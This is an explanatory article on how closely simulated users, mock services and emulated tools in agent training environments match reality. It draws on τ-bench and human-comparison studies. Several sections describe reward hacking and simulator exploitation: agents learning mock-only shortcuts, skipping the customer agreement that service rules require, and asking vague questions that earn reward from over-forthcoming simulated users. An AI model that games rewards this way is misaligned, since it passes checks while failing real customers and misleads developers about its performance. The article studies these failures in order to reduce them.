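# Fidelity of simulated users, tools and services in agent training environments

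## What is simulated when an agent is trained, and what is fidelity?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by talking to a user and calling tools. It might look up an order, ask a question or cancel a booking. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task many times and is updated to make the behavior that scored well more likely. The agent makes these attempts in a training environment, which consists of the user, the tools, the data behind the tools, and the rule that turns an outcome into a reward.

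Most of what an agent interacts with in training is usually a stand-in for the real thing. A simulated user plays the human side of the conversation, and today is mostly another language model. Developers either prompt a general assistant model to act as a customer (a role-played user) or train a model on what real people wrote (a trained user simulator). A mock service is code that imitates a real service's interface and keeps its own data. With an emulated tool, a language model writes the response that code would otherwise compute. A clone is a self-hosted copy of a website or application that developers can reset and inspect.

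Fidelity is how closely a stand-in's responses, and the results of acting on it, match those of the real thing. A mock service that returns a perfectly formatted receipt for a refund is still inaccurate if the real service would have refused the refund. The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between an agent's behaviour or success in simulation and in reality.

### A refund desk

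Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Customers write in, and the agent can look up their orders and how they paid, then send money back through an outside company's payments service. The agent must also follow the shop's business rules, or service rules. It can give refunds only within 30 days of delivery, only to the card used for payment, and only after the customer has agreed to the amount.

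In training, a language model plays the customer. Its prompt describes a woman whose $60 kettle arrived cracked. She wants her money back but has lost the order number. A mock payments service, perhaps a few hundred lines of Python, keeps a table of payments and marks a row as refunded when the agent makes the right API call. When the conversation ends, an end-state check compares the final data with what the developers expect, which is one refund of $60 to the right card and no other change. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

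### Why real customers and live services are rare in training

The shop could train the agent on real customers and the live payments service. Fidelity would be perfect, but the agent would botch many conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out that researchers have limited access to human users and that exposing people to undertrained models is risky. Mistakes with tools can be worse, because some cannot be undone. Money sent to the wrong card may never be recovered, and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the similar example of a web agent that submits, deletes or sends something by mistake.

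Reinforcement learning also requires many attempts at the same task from the same starting point, which is hard to arrange on a real service because after one successful attempt the kettle's refund has already gone through. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) observes that most environments lack a reliable way to reset. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds mock applications for agents that operate a computer, rules out training on real websites because of logins and rate limits, and because developers cannot set, inspect or restore a site's state programmatically. Simulation is also faster. Each attempt in a realistic environment ties up a live page, an emulator or a virtual machine, as *MintAct* (2026) notes, while lightweight synthetic environments run in parallel in batches. But synthetic environments "must preserve enough structure to transfer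 to real software", according to *PhoneBuddy* (2026), which trains phone-operating agents on both mock and real apps.

Dialogue researchers faced the same problem long before language models. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes how groups working on spoken dialogue systems fitted statistical models of users to transcripts, then let a system learn by trial and error against the model. The transcripts alone were far too few to cover the possible conversations and might not have included the best strategy.

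### How the agent learns from an episode

An episode is one run of a task, from the opening message to the final check. The agent's policy is its learned behaviour, defined formally as a probability for each possible next message or tool call, given what the agent has seen so far. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the model to make the actions in well-rewarded episodes more probable.

"Well-rewarded" needs a yardstick. One common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt only with the others in its group:

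advantage = (reward of this attempt − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the refund agent tries the kettle case eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. A single success in eight attempts would get +2.65. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

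The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when an attempt receives one reward at the end, every token in it receives the same value. GRPO therefore cannot distinguish the steps that earned the reward from the rest. Training makes whatever set the successful attempts apart more frequent, so it can reinforce behavior that relies on a quirk of the mock payments service as strongly as it reinforces good service.

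### One episode of τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark with the same design as the refund desk. It was meant for testing agents, but its score of 0 or 1 at the end of an episode can equally be used as a training reward. Its retail half has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which can change the data.

In one retail task, GPT-4 plays a customer named Mei Davis, following an instruction that the agent never sees. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

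The agent starts with the service rules and a list of tools. Mei makes her request, and the agent must call lookup functions to find her order. She sees only the agent's messages. Each tool is a Python function acting on the database, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result. Mei's replies are sampled from a language model, so they vary from run to run. Since the rules allow a delivered order only one return or one exchange, the agent must work out both savings ($54.04 for the return, $41.64 for the exchange), tell her, get her agreement, and call the return function with the right order, item and card. The customer model then outputs a stop marker, which ends the episode.

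The final check tests whether the database is identical to the one expected outcome and whether the agent's messages contain both figures. The reward is the product of the two results, so an agent that returns the bottle correctly but never mentions the $41.64 gets zero. The wording of the agent's replies otherwise makes no difference. This check only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote instructions that allowed two outcomes.

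They also acknowledge that a reward of 1 is necessary for success but may not be sufficient, because an agent can break the rules by issuing the return without asking Mei first and still leave the database in the correct state. The tool code enforces some rules (a payment method that is not in the customer's profile produces an error), while others exist only in the rules document. The databases and rules are deliberately simplified versions of real ones.

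### Transitions and rewards

Reinforcement-learning theory describes all these parts with two functions. The reward function is the checker, which assigns the score. The transition function gives the probability of each next state of the world after an action. Suh and colleagues place the user in the transition function because what the agent sees next depends on how the person, or the simulator, reacts to its last message. The tools belong there too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-based simulators, accordingly treats web pages, terminal outputs, service responses and user replies as one kind of object, the predicted result of an action.

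A training environment can therefore be wrong in two places. If the mock payments service allows a refund that the real company would refuse, the transition function is wrong. If the check ignores whether the customer agreed to the amount, the reward function is wrong. The shop can use this distinction to decide what to repair, but the two errors are not fully separate. The end-state check reads the mock's own table, so even a flawless check will pass a refund that the real company would have refused.

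*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a formal version of this overlap. Whenever a wrong transition function reverses the ranking of two policies, one can construct a wrong reward function that does the same. The converse is false because some reward errors have no corresponding transition error.

### How far a small error can carry

A standard result, the simulation lemma, gives a worst case for how much a nearly faithful simulator can mislead. It measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Suppose the distance between simulation and reality is at most ε at every step, whatever has happened so far and whatever the agent has just done. With ε = 0.01, the probability of any event at that step, such as "the customer gives up", differs by at most one percentage point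 between simulation and reality. A step includes the response and any change in the data behind it.

Now imagine the same agent in two copies of an episode, one real and one simulated. As long as the two histories agree, the agent behaves identically in both. The next responses come from distributions at most ε apart, and it is always possible to pair up the random draws so that the responses coincide with probability at least 1 − ε. After H steps the histories still agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. Where they agree, the final rewards are equal. Where they have parted, rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Hence

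|expected real reward − expected simulated reward| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

For ε = 0.01 and H = 30, the simple form Hε gives 0.30 and the exact form gives 0.26. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the exact form and uses a two-state example to show that it cannot be improved. In the refund desk's version of that example, the real payments service has a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step, while the mock never fails. An agent that always succeeds in training would succeed 74% of the time over 30 steps with the real service.

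The same reasoning limits the loss from choosing a policy in simulation. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the simulator falls short of the best policy for reality by at most twice the bound, here 0.52, which is large on a scale that ends at 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that when the environment gives a reward at every step instead of once at the end, the worst-case error grows with the square of the horizon, because an early error can reduce every later reward.

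The figure of 0.30 is a worst-case bound rather than an estimate, and most errors are not worst cases. No simulated customer could come close to an ε of 0.01 if exact wording counts, because two people with the same complaint seldom type the same sentence. In that case ε is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. The bound can be informative only if two replies count as the same whenever the agent would continue in the same way after either.

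### Why training makes the error grow

The bound requires an ε that holds everywhere the agent goes, but in practice developers estimate fidelity on data they already have, such as logged calls to the payments service, old chat transcripts, and conversations with the agent from before it was trained. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma in which the error is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, so the average changes when the policy does, even if the simulator stays the same.

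Training does change the policy, and in a particular direction. Suppose the real payments service accepts a refund only with the payment's own reference number, which the agent must look up, while the mock also accepts the order number. Before training, the agent takes this shortcut in 1% of its attempts. The proper route succeeds 60% of the time in both worlds. The shortcut always works in the mock and never in reality. Since the shortcut wins more often in simulation, reinforcement learning makes it more common, say up to 90%:

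| | Attempts using the shortcut | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| After training | 90% | 96% | 6% |

A developer who compared the two services on the untrained agent's attempts would have found that they agreed 99% of the time, and the training curve would have looked excellent.

This is simulator exploitation, which means learning behaviour that earns reward only because the stand-in differs from reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a closely matching definition, in which a simulator is exploitable if there are two policies such that the first has the higher expected reward in simulation and the second has the higher expected reward in reality. Replacing the simulated and real transition functions with two reward functions turns this into a definition of reward hacking, the more familiar failure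 in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure of success. An agent can do either without intending to cheat.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators learned from 10,000 recorded rows of a walking robot, none of which included a fall. The simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training but useless for training a policy. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes when tested in physics. The failed policies had moved to states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a comparison policy, and the simulator's errors there favoured them. A simulated refund desk could have the same problem if it were built only from smooth refunds, with no record of a refusal.

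Something similar happens in conversation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent against a language model that played the user and was set to give nearly deterministic replies. Training reward stayed high while the agent got worse at the tasks, which the paper attributes to the agent finding phrasings that this particular model tended to respond to favourably. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes simulated users that agree with the agent's mistakes, a flaw that an agent is likely to learn to exploit.

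### Harmless and exploitable inaccuracy

Some differences from reality are harmless. The mock's receipt numbers can be nonsense and its kettles can have the wrong price, as long as the agent's best actions would be the same with the correct values. Chen and colleagues argue that agent training needs diverse, informative and causally sound interaction data, rather than perfectly realistic environments. They report that agents trained entirely on responses from a language model matched agents trained by standard methods in the original environments. Those originals were benchmark environments rather than live services, so the result supports their claim but doesn't establish how widely it holds.

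An inaccuracy is exploitable when it changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and how closely a simulation resembles the real environment is a poor guide to whether that happens. Li and colleagues describe simulated web pages that look almost identical to the true page but lack the one detail that decides the next action, such as the product the agent is supposed to buy. A similarity score would rate such a page above one that differs in most of its text but keeps that detail, even though the second page could lead the agent to the right action.

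Errors can also disadvantage the agent. If the mock wrongly refuses refunds on split payments, the agent learns to avoid an approach that would have worked. This again reverses the ranking of policies, and customers with split payments lose out. But the agent gains no false reward and soon stops triggering the error, whereas it learns to repeat actions that trigger errors in its favour.

Removing every exploitable error from a simulator is unrealistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, almost any imperfect simulator reverses the ranking of some pair of policies once the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, even among policies close to the best. The size of the reversal is what matters in practice, so the paper defines a tolerance below which reversals do not count. Its rule of thumb agrees with the earlier arithmetic,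 in that an error of 0.01 per step over an effective horizon of 30 rules out only reversals larger than about 0.30 of the maximum reward. For simulated customers, the error to look for is one that makes the agent's job easier or harder than it is with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf language models can substantially distort the difficulty of an interaction.

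## How closely do simulated users match real people?

The direct way to measure a simulated customer's fidelity is to have a person type the customer's messages while keeping the agent, tools and task the same. Any difference in how the conversations go, or in how often the agent succeeds, then comes from the user. Two studies from 2026 did this on τ-bench.

### 451 people and 31 language models

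For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants read one of τ-bench's customer instructions and played that customer in a chat with an agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, including airline bookings and retail, for a total of 495 conversations. Afterwards, participants filled in a survey about whether the agent had succeeded and how the conversation had felt. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Developers had fine-tuned four of these models to imitate users or to write more like humans.

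The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour. Communication style includes message length, the share of messages with three words or fewer, and politeness markers like "please" and "sorry". Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early, measured for example by the number of order numbers and email addresses per message. Clarification counts expressions of doubt and certainty, and questions back to the agent. Error reaction counts expressions of frustration, accusations and changes of approach ("on second thought"). All the counts come from word lists and pattern matching.

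### From word counts to an index

For each of these measures, call the simulator's value M and the human value H. The Sørensen–Dice score is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used a politeness marker in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3% of theirs. The smaller value is 15.3, so the score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 = 47.6. For very short messages GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% against 29.0% for people, which gives only 6.7. The mean of such scores is the score for the dimension. (Zhou and colleagues score each simulator against the three human groups separately and then average, so these pooled percentages only approximate their calculation.)

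The formula depends only on the ratio of the two values. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, in 14.6% of messages against 7.3%, and scored 66.7. A simulator that did so half as often as people would get the same score. A difference between 1% and 2% lowers the score as much as one between 30% and 60%, so rare habits count as much as common ones. The score also compares only averages, so a simulator that always plays a moderately polite customer could get a perfect score for politeness even if some real people are very polite and others are rude.

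A simulated user may write unlike a person and still present the agent with a task of the same difficulty. To test this, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty, using the agent's average success across all the simulators. They then compute an expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (share of tasks in the bin) × |success with simulator − success with people|

The ECE formula drops the sign of each difference, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If an agent's success rate is 10 points higher with the simulator than with real people on half the tasks and 10 points lower on the other half, its overall success rate is the same with both, but the ECE is 0.10.

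The last ingredient is ratings. The language model fills in the survey for the conversations that people rated, and its score is 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index (USI) is the plain average of all six parts:

USI = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + 100 × (1 − ECE) + ratings) / 6

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 31 models, averaging 76.0 across six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3). Comparing the human groups with one another gives 92.7, which is roughly what a perfect simulator would score.

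| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | ECE (lower is better) | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, against other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 0.111 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
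| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 0.101 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The index averages these six numbers, though they have little to do with each other. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the agent's success matched its success with people as closely as one human group matched another, yet the model ranks fourth from the bottom on the index. It is a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1 for a developer who mainly needs tasks of realistic difficulty, but not for one who needs realistic wording. Zhou and colleagues describe the index as a summary and recommend reporting its parts separately.

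### Polite, forthcoming customers

The models differ most from people in communication style, where no model scored above 60.8. In addition to the evidence from word lists, a separate formality classifier labelled 70% of one default simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

Simulated customers also tend to give their information all at once. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed just a name and a postcode, and the agent failed to find the account. The participant answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked about the order, and the conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, introduced itself in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and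 finished in three messages.

Zhou and colleagues also report that simulated users push back less when the agent makes a mistake. In an airline task, when the wrong booking came up, a human participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. When GPT-4o played the user and a booking turned out to be for a different trip, it apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

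The evidence that simulated users don't push back is weaker than the evidence on politeness. The error-reaction scores count words in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, and the example conversations were chosen to illustrate the pattern. The results also vary by model. GPT-4o changed approach more often than people did, in 19.1% of messages compared with 8.4%. On the subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini did so less often than people, in 8% compared with 12%, and expressed frustration in 1.3% of its messages, the same rate as people.

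The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". It did worse with the four fine-tuned models, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions rather than to realism.

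Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a real customer on the 50 tasks by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Politeness markers fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and frustration decreased even though the prompt asked for it. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so another prompt might do better.

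### Ratings and rewards

Language models also rate agents more favorably than people do. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 in detail, whose agreement with the participants' ratings was close to the average for the models. Its ratings of whether the agent felt human-like, with "no", "partially" and "yes" as the options, averaged 1.11 steps higher than the participants', or 55% of the scale. Its ratings were 0.83 steps too high on whether the customer would use the agent again, and its overall score was too high by 18% of the scale. However, its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

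The end-state check did little better at matching people's opinions. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Cramér's V, which measures the association between reward and judgement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.168. Ratings for efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities looked almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

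These figures rule out using the reward to measure customer satisfaction, but they don't prove that the check is wrong. A customer can leave happy without noticing that the refund went to the wrong card, and a correct refusal can leave a customer without what they came for. When participants reported that the agent had refused because of the service rules and had clearly explained why, the agent earned a reward of 1 in 81% of cases.

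### Better models are not reliably better customers

Stronger models do not reliably play people more convincingly. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers, and found a dependable relationship only among OpenAI's GPT models. Their scores rise from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among Google's models, the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

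Newer models still score well below people. *MIMESIS*, a paper mainly about a user simulator trained on human conversations, recomputes the index without the ratings. On this version, people score 91.8, GPT-5.5 scores 76.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.1 and Claude Opus 5 69.3. DeepSeek-V3.1, a considerably older model, scores about the same as GPT-5.5, with its earlier results averaging 76.4 over the same five parts.

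This is probably because developers train assistants to be helpful and explicit, and better assistants are more helpful and explicit. In one retail task in *MIMESIS*, the customer is a private person who dislikes sharing information. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode before giving them, whereas GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them without asking why.

### Whose behaviour does the simulator match?

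The comparisons so far average over participants in one country. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They divided the Americans by age and by dialect, into white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 members. With GPT-4o as the agent, each participant completed four tasks from a set of 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels.

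Before involving people, the researchers ran all 115 retail tasks with the same agent, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of almost 9 points. Contamination may explain some of the spread, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is recent enough that its training data could include τ-bench.

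A spread like this matters less when the goal is only to find out which of two set-ups is better. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside a person, swapped the simulated user on 60 tasks and found that human participation helped every time, though the size of the benefit changed. However, the test involved no real people, and simulators that share a bias will give similar results.

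In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. Its average success rate with simulated users on the same 18 tasks was 50% by design, because the six levels of simulated success run from 0% to 100% in equal steps. The calibration error was 15.1 points, but the averages differ by only about five because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%.

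I would discount the first of those gaps somewhat.

Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time, so fresh simulated runs of the hardest tasks would probably have produced some successes too. This effect can't explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks, where the success rate in fresh runs should, if anything, rise towards the 68% average for all retail tasks. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

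The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though that group included just 22 AAVE speakers. The agent often chose the right action but got the details wrong, such as sending the right refund to the wrong card. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English.

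The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans. The agent's success rates in those three countries ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

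These calibration figures describe the default simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues removed identity cues from the instructions and did not ask the model to imitate any dialect. When two groups' success rates differ by 11.2 points, a single default customer's rate must be off by at least 5.6 points for at least one of them.

The study agrees with Zhou and colleagues that simulated users are more polite than people. Its simulated users included a politeness marker in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The study found little difference in words per message, whereas Zhou and colleagues found simulated users much wordier. This may be because the two studies used different agents, and a customer's replies depend on what the agent asks.

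### Frontier models make the task easier, small ones harder

*MIMESIS* reports the largest gaps in agent success between simulated and real users. In its tests, a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. With Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small models not trained as user simulators, success fell to 47.6% and 48.7%, about 15 points below the rate with real users. With simulators trained for the purpose, it stayed within 10.3 points of that rate.

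The three frontier models have calibration errors of 0.188 to 0.208, the same range as their gaps in overall success (18.8 to 20.8 points). The two can match only if the errors in all the difficulty bins have the same sign. So the frontier models seem to have made tasks easier at every level of difficulty, not only in a few awkward cases.

The human figure, however, may have been measured with a different agent. It is identical to the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and the scores for agreement between people also match theirs. If *MIMESIS* reused those conversations, its comparison changes the agent as well as the user, and some of the 19 to 21 point difference may come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2. This problem doesn't affect the difference of about 35 points between frontier and small models as users, because all of those conversations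 had the same agent.

Here too, a simulated user that sounds human may not present a realistic level of difficulty. Qwen3-8B scored 58.7 for similarity to people in communication style, above GPT-5.5's 55.2, but its calibration error of 0.469 was by far the worst in the comparison.

### Paid participants are not customers

The people in the τ-bench experiments were paid to act out goals that someone else had written, and this affects the success rates. If a participant is told to return a water bottle but misreads the instruction and returns a pet bed, the end-state check records a failure. A real customer who asked to return the pet bed would have wanted to do so, and the agent would have served her correctly.

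Such slips may be common. Seshadri and colleagues examined by hand 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the people's mistakes were ordinary misunderstandings that an agent has to cope with, but others may have happened only because the participant was working from a script. To the extent that they did, the experiments understate how well the agent would do with real customers and overstate how much easier simulated users are to deal with.

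Other features of the design have the opposite effect. Participants had no money at stake, so they had less reason to get angry. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the conversations, and kept only those where it judged that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey with care. This removes careless participants, even though some real customers are careless. In a check on 51 conversations, the screen also rejected 6 of the 40 that an author considered acceptable.

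All the success rates with people come from one benchmark, τ-bench, and if *MIMESIS* did reuse earlier conversations, they come from only two sets of participants. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that later audits found faults in the tasks and rewards of the version they used. These faults should affect the comparison between people and simulators less than the absolute success rates, since both groups faced the same tasks. They may still affect the comparison a little, because a check that accepts only one outcome most penalizes conversations that take an unexpected course, and people's conversations probably do that more often.

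Evidence from people pursuing their own goals is thinner and comes from general chat instead of customer service. *MIMESIS* reports results on RealUserSim, a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with 600 from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Frontier models matched the real user's persona in 95% to 99% of cases. They matched how information came out over the conversation in only 52% to 70%, and its pacing in 40% to 73%. This supports the finding about customers who tell the agent everything at once, with evidence from real users who weren't acting.

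Simulated users are sometimes more critical than real people. In another real conversation that *MIMESIS* reproduces, someone learning English asked an assistant for corrections, and the assistant claimed to have added commas that were not there. The learner thanked it and kept chatting. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were each asked to write the learner's next message, all three objected that the corrections made no sense.

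## What do agents learn from users who are too helpful?

An agent scores too high in tests when simulated customers volunteer details and agree easily. An agent trained with such customers also learns to draw out whatever a particular customer gives away.

Role-played users tend to reveal too much because the language model playing the customer is given the whole goal but must act as if the agent had to discover it. Simulated users of recommender systems, which suggest products or films, have the same problem. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) identifies two recurrent faults in language models that play shoppers: they have access to the item the system should find, and they accept suggestions unrealistically often.

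### Four kinds of help at the refund desk

Suppose the kettle customer's prompt also contains her email address, the delivery date, the shop's internal name for her card (credit_card_4417), and the fact that she wants to keep a $35 toaster from the same order. She has still lost the order number.

The agent asks, "Is there anything else you can tell me?" The simulated customer gives her email address, the purchase date, the item (a toaster) and the card she paid with. The agent finds the payment, refunds $60 and gets a reward of 1. A real customer would more likely say "No, it's just cracked", and the agent would have no way to find the order.

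GRPO turns this difference into a learned preference for the vague question. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts. Four ask the vague question and all succeed. The other four ask for the email address, the item and the date one by one, and two of them fail because the agent forgets a question. The mean reward is 0.75, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The vague attempts average +0.58 and the specific ones −0.58. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to ask for the email address, even though it would need to ask a real customer for it.

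Now suppose the agent mistakenly proposes $95, the price of the kettle and the toaster together. The simulated customer replies, "Yes, that's perfect, thank you!" The agent refunds $95 and gets a reward of 0, as it would have without asking. If the agent has the right amount in 80% of its attempts, it succeeds 80% of the time with a customer who agrees to everything, whether it asks or not. If a customer caught four out of five wrong amounts and the agent then corrected them, asking would raise success to 96%. The compliant customer therefore gives the agent no reason to keep asking for the agreement that the service rules require.

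A simulated user who never loses patience can teach an agent to ask too many questions. Suppose an agent handling a refund for a kettle asks the customer twelve questions, including her name, her postcode and the kettle's colour. She answers them all, and the agent earns the same reward of 1 as it would after three questions. If the extra questions prevent even a few mistakes, training favours them. Suppose the twelve-question agent succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and a three-question agent 90%. If a real customer has a 5% chance of giving up at each question, those rates fall to 51% and 77%, so the three-question agent does better.

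An agent tells a simulated customer that it will send her refund to a gift card on her account. The customer replies, "No, it has to go to credit_card_4417," and the agent corrects itself and earns a reward of 1. A real customer has never seen that identifier and may not know that the shop refunds only the original card. She might well accept the gift card, and the refund would break the shop's rules. The agent has learned to guess and wait for a correction instead of looking up the payment.

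### An agent that learned to ask for more

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, saw the vague question emerge in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a "clarifier" that reads a τ-bench agent's tool calls and decides whether to ask the simulated user a question. Its reward measures how much the exchange reveals about the customer's goal:

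reward = average log-probability of the goal's tokens after the exchange − the same average before it

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. When the agent asks how she wants to pay, the average log-probability of the goal's tokens rises from −3.26 to −2.62. The reward is 0.65, meaning that a typical token became almost twice as probable. When the agent asks her to confirm the exchange, the average falls slightly and the reward is −0.05. This discourages the agent from asking for confirmation, even though a shop may require it. The customer's answer about payment also contains the identifier "gift_card_7711863", which few real shoppers could give from memory.

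In preliminary runs with a cooperative customer prompt, the clarifier soon learned to repeat generic questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The prompt told the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, and it revealed more each time the clarifier asked one of these questions. Deng and colleagues report that this strategy earned high rewards but failed in more complex cases that required precise questions. They give no figures for the failure. Their reward function also rewards disclosure directly, so the clarifier probably learns this exploit more readily than it would with an end-state check.

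The researchers switched to a stricter customer for training, one who answers generic questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." After training, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success on retail and airline tasks rose from 15.4% without a clarifier to 17.8% with the trained one. In retail, the gain was about two of the 115 tasks. It is unclear how much the strictness contributed, because there was no full comparison run with the lenient customer.

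The same experiments suggest that needless questions can hurt an agent's performance even in simulation. As Deng and colleagues allowed more clarifying questions, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the decline to redundant conversation distracting the agent. Larger models without such training asked between 2.7 and 5.1 questions per task, so a model's earlier training, and not just a patient simulated user, can cause over-asking.

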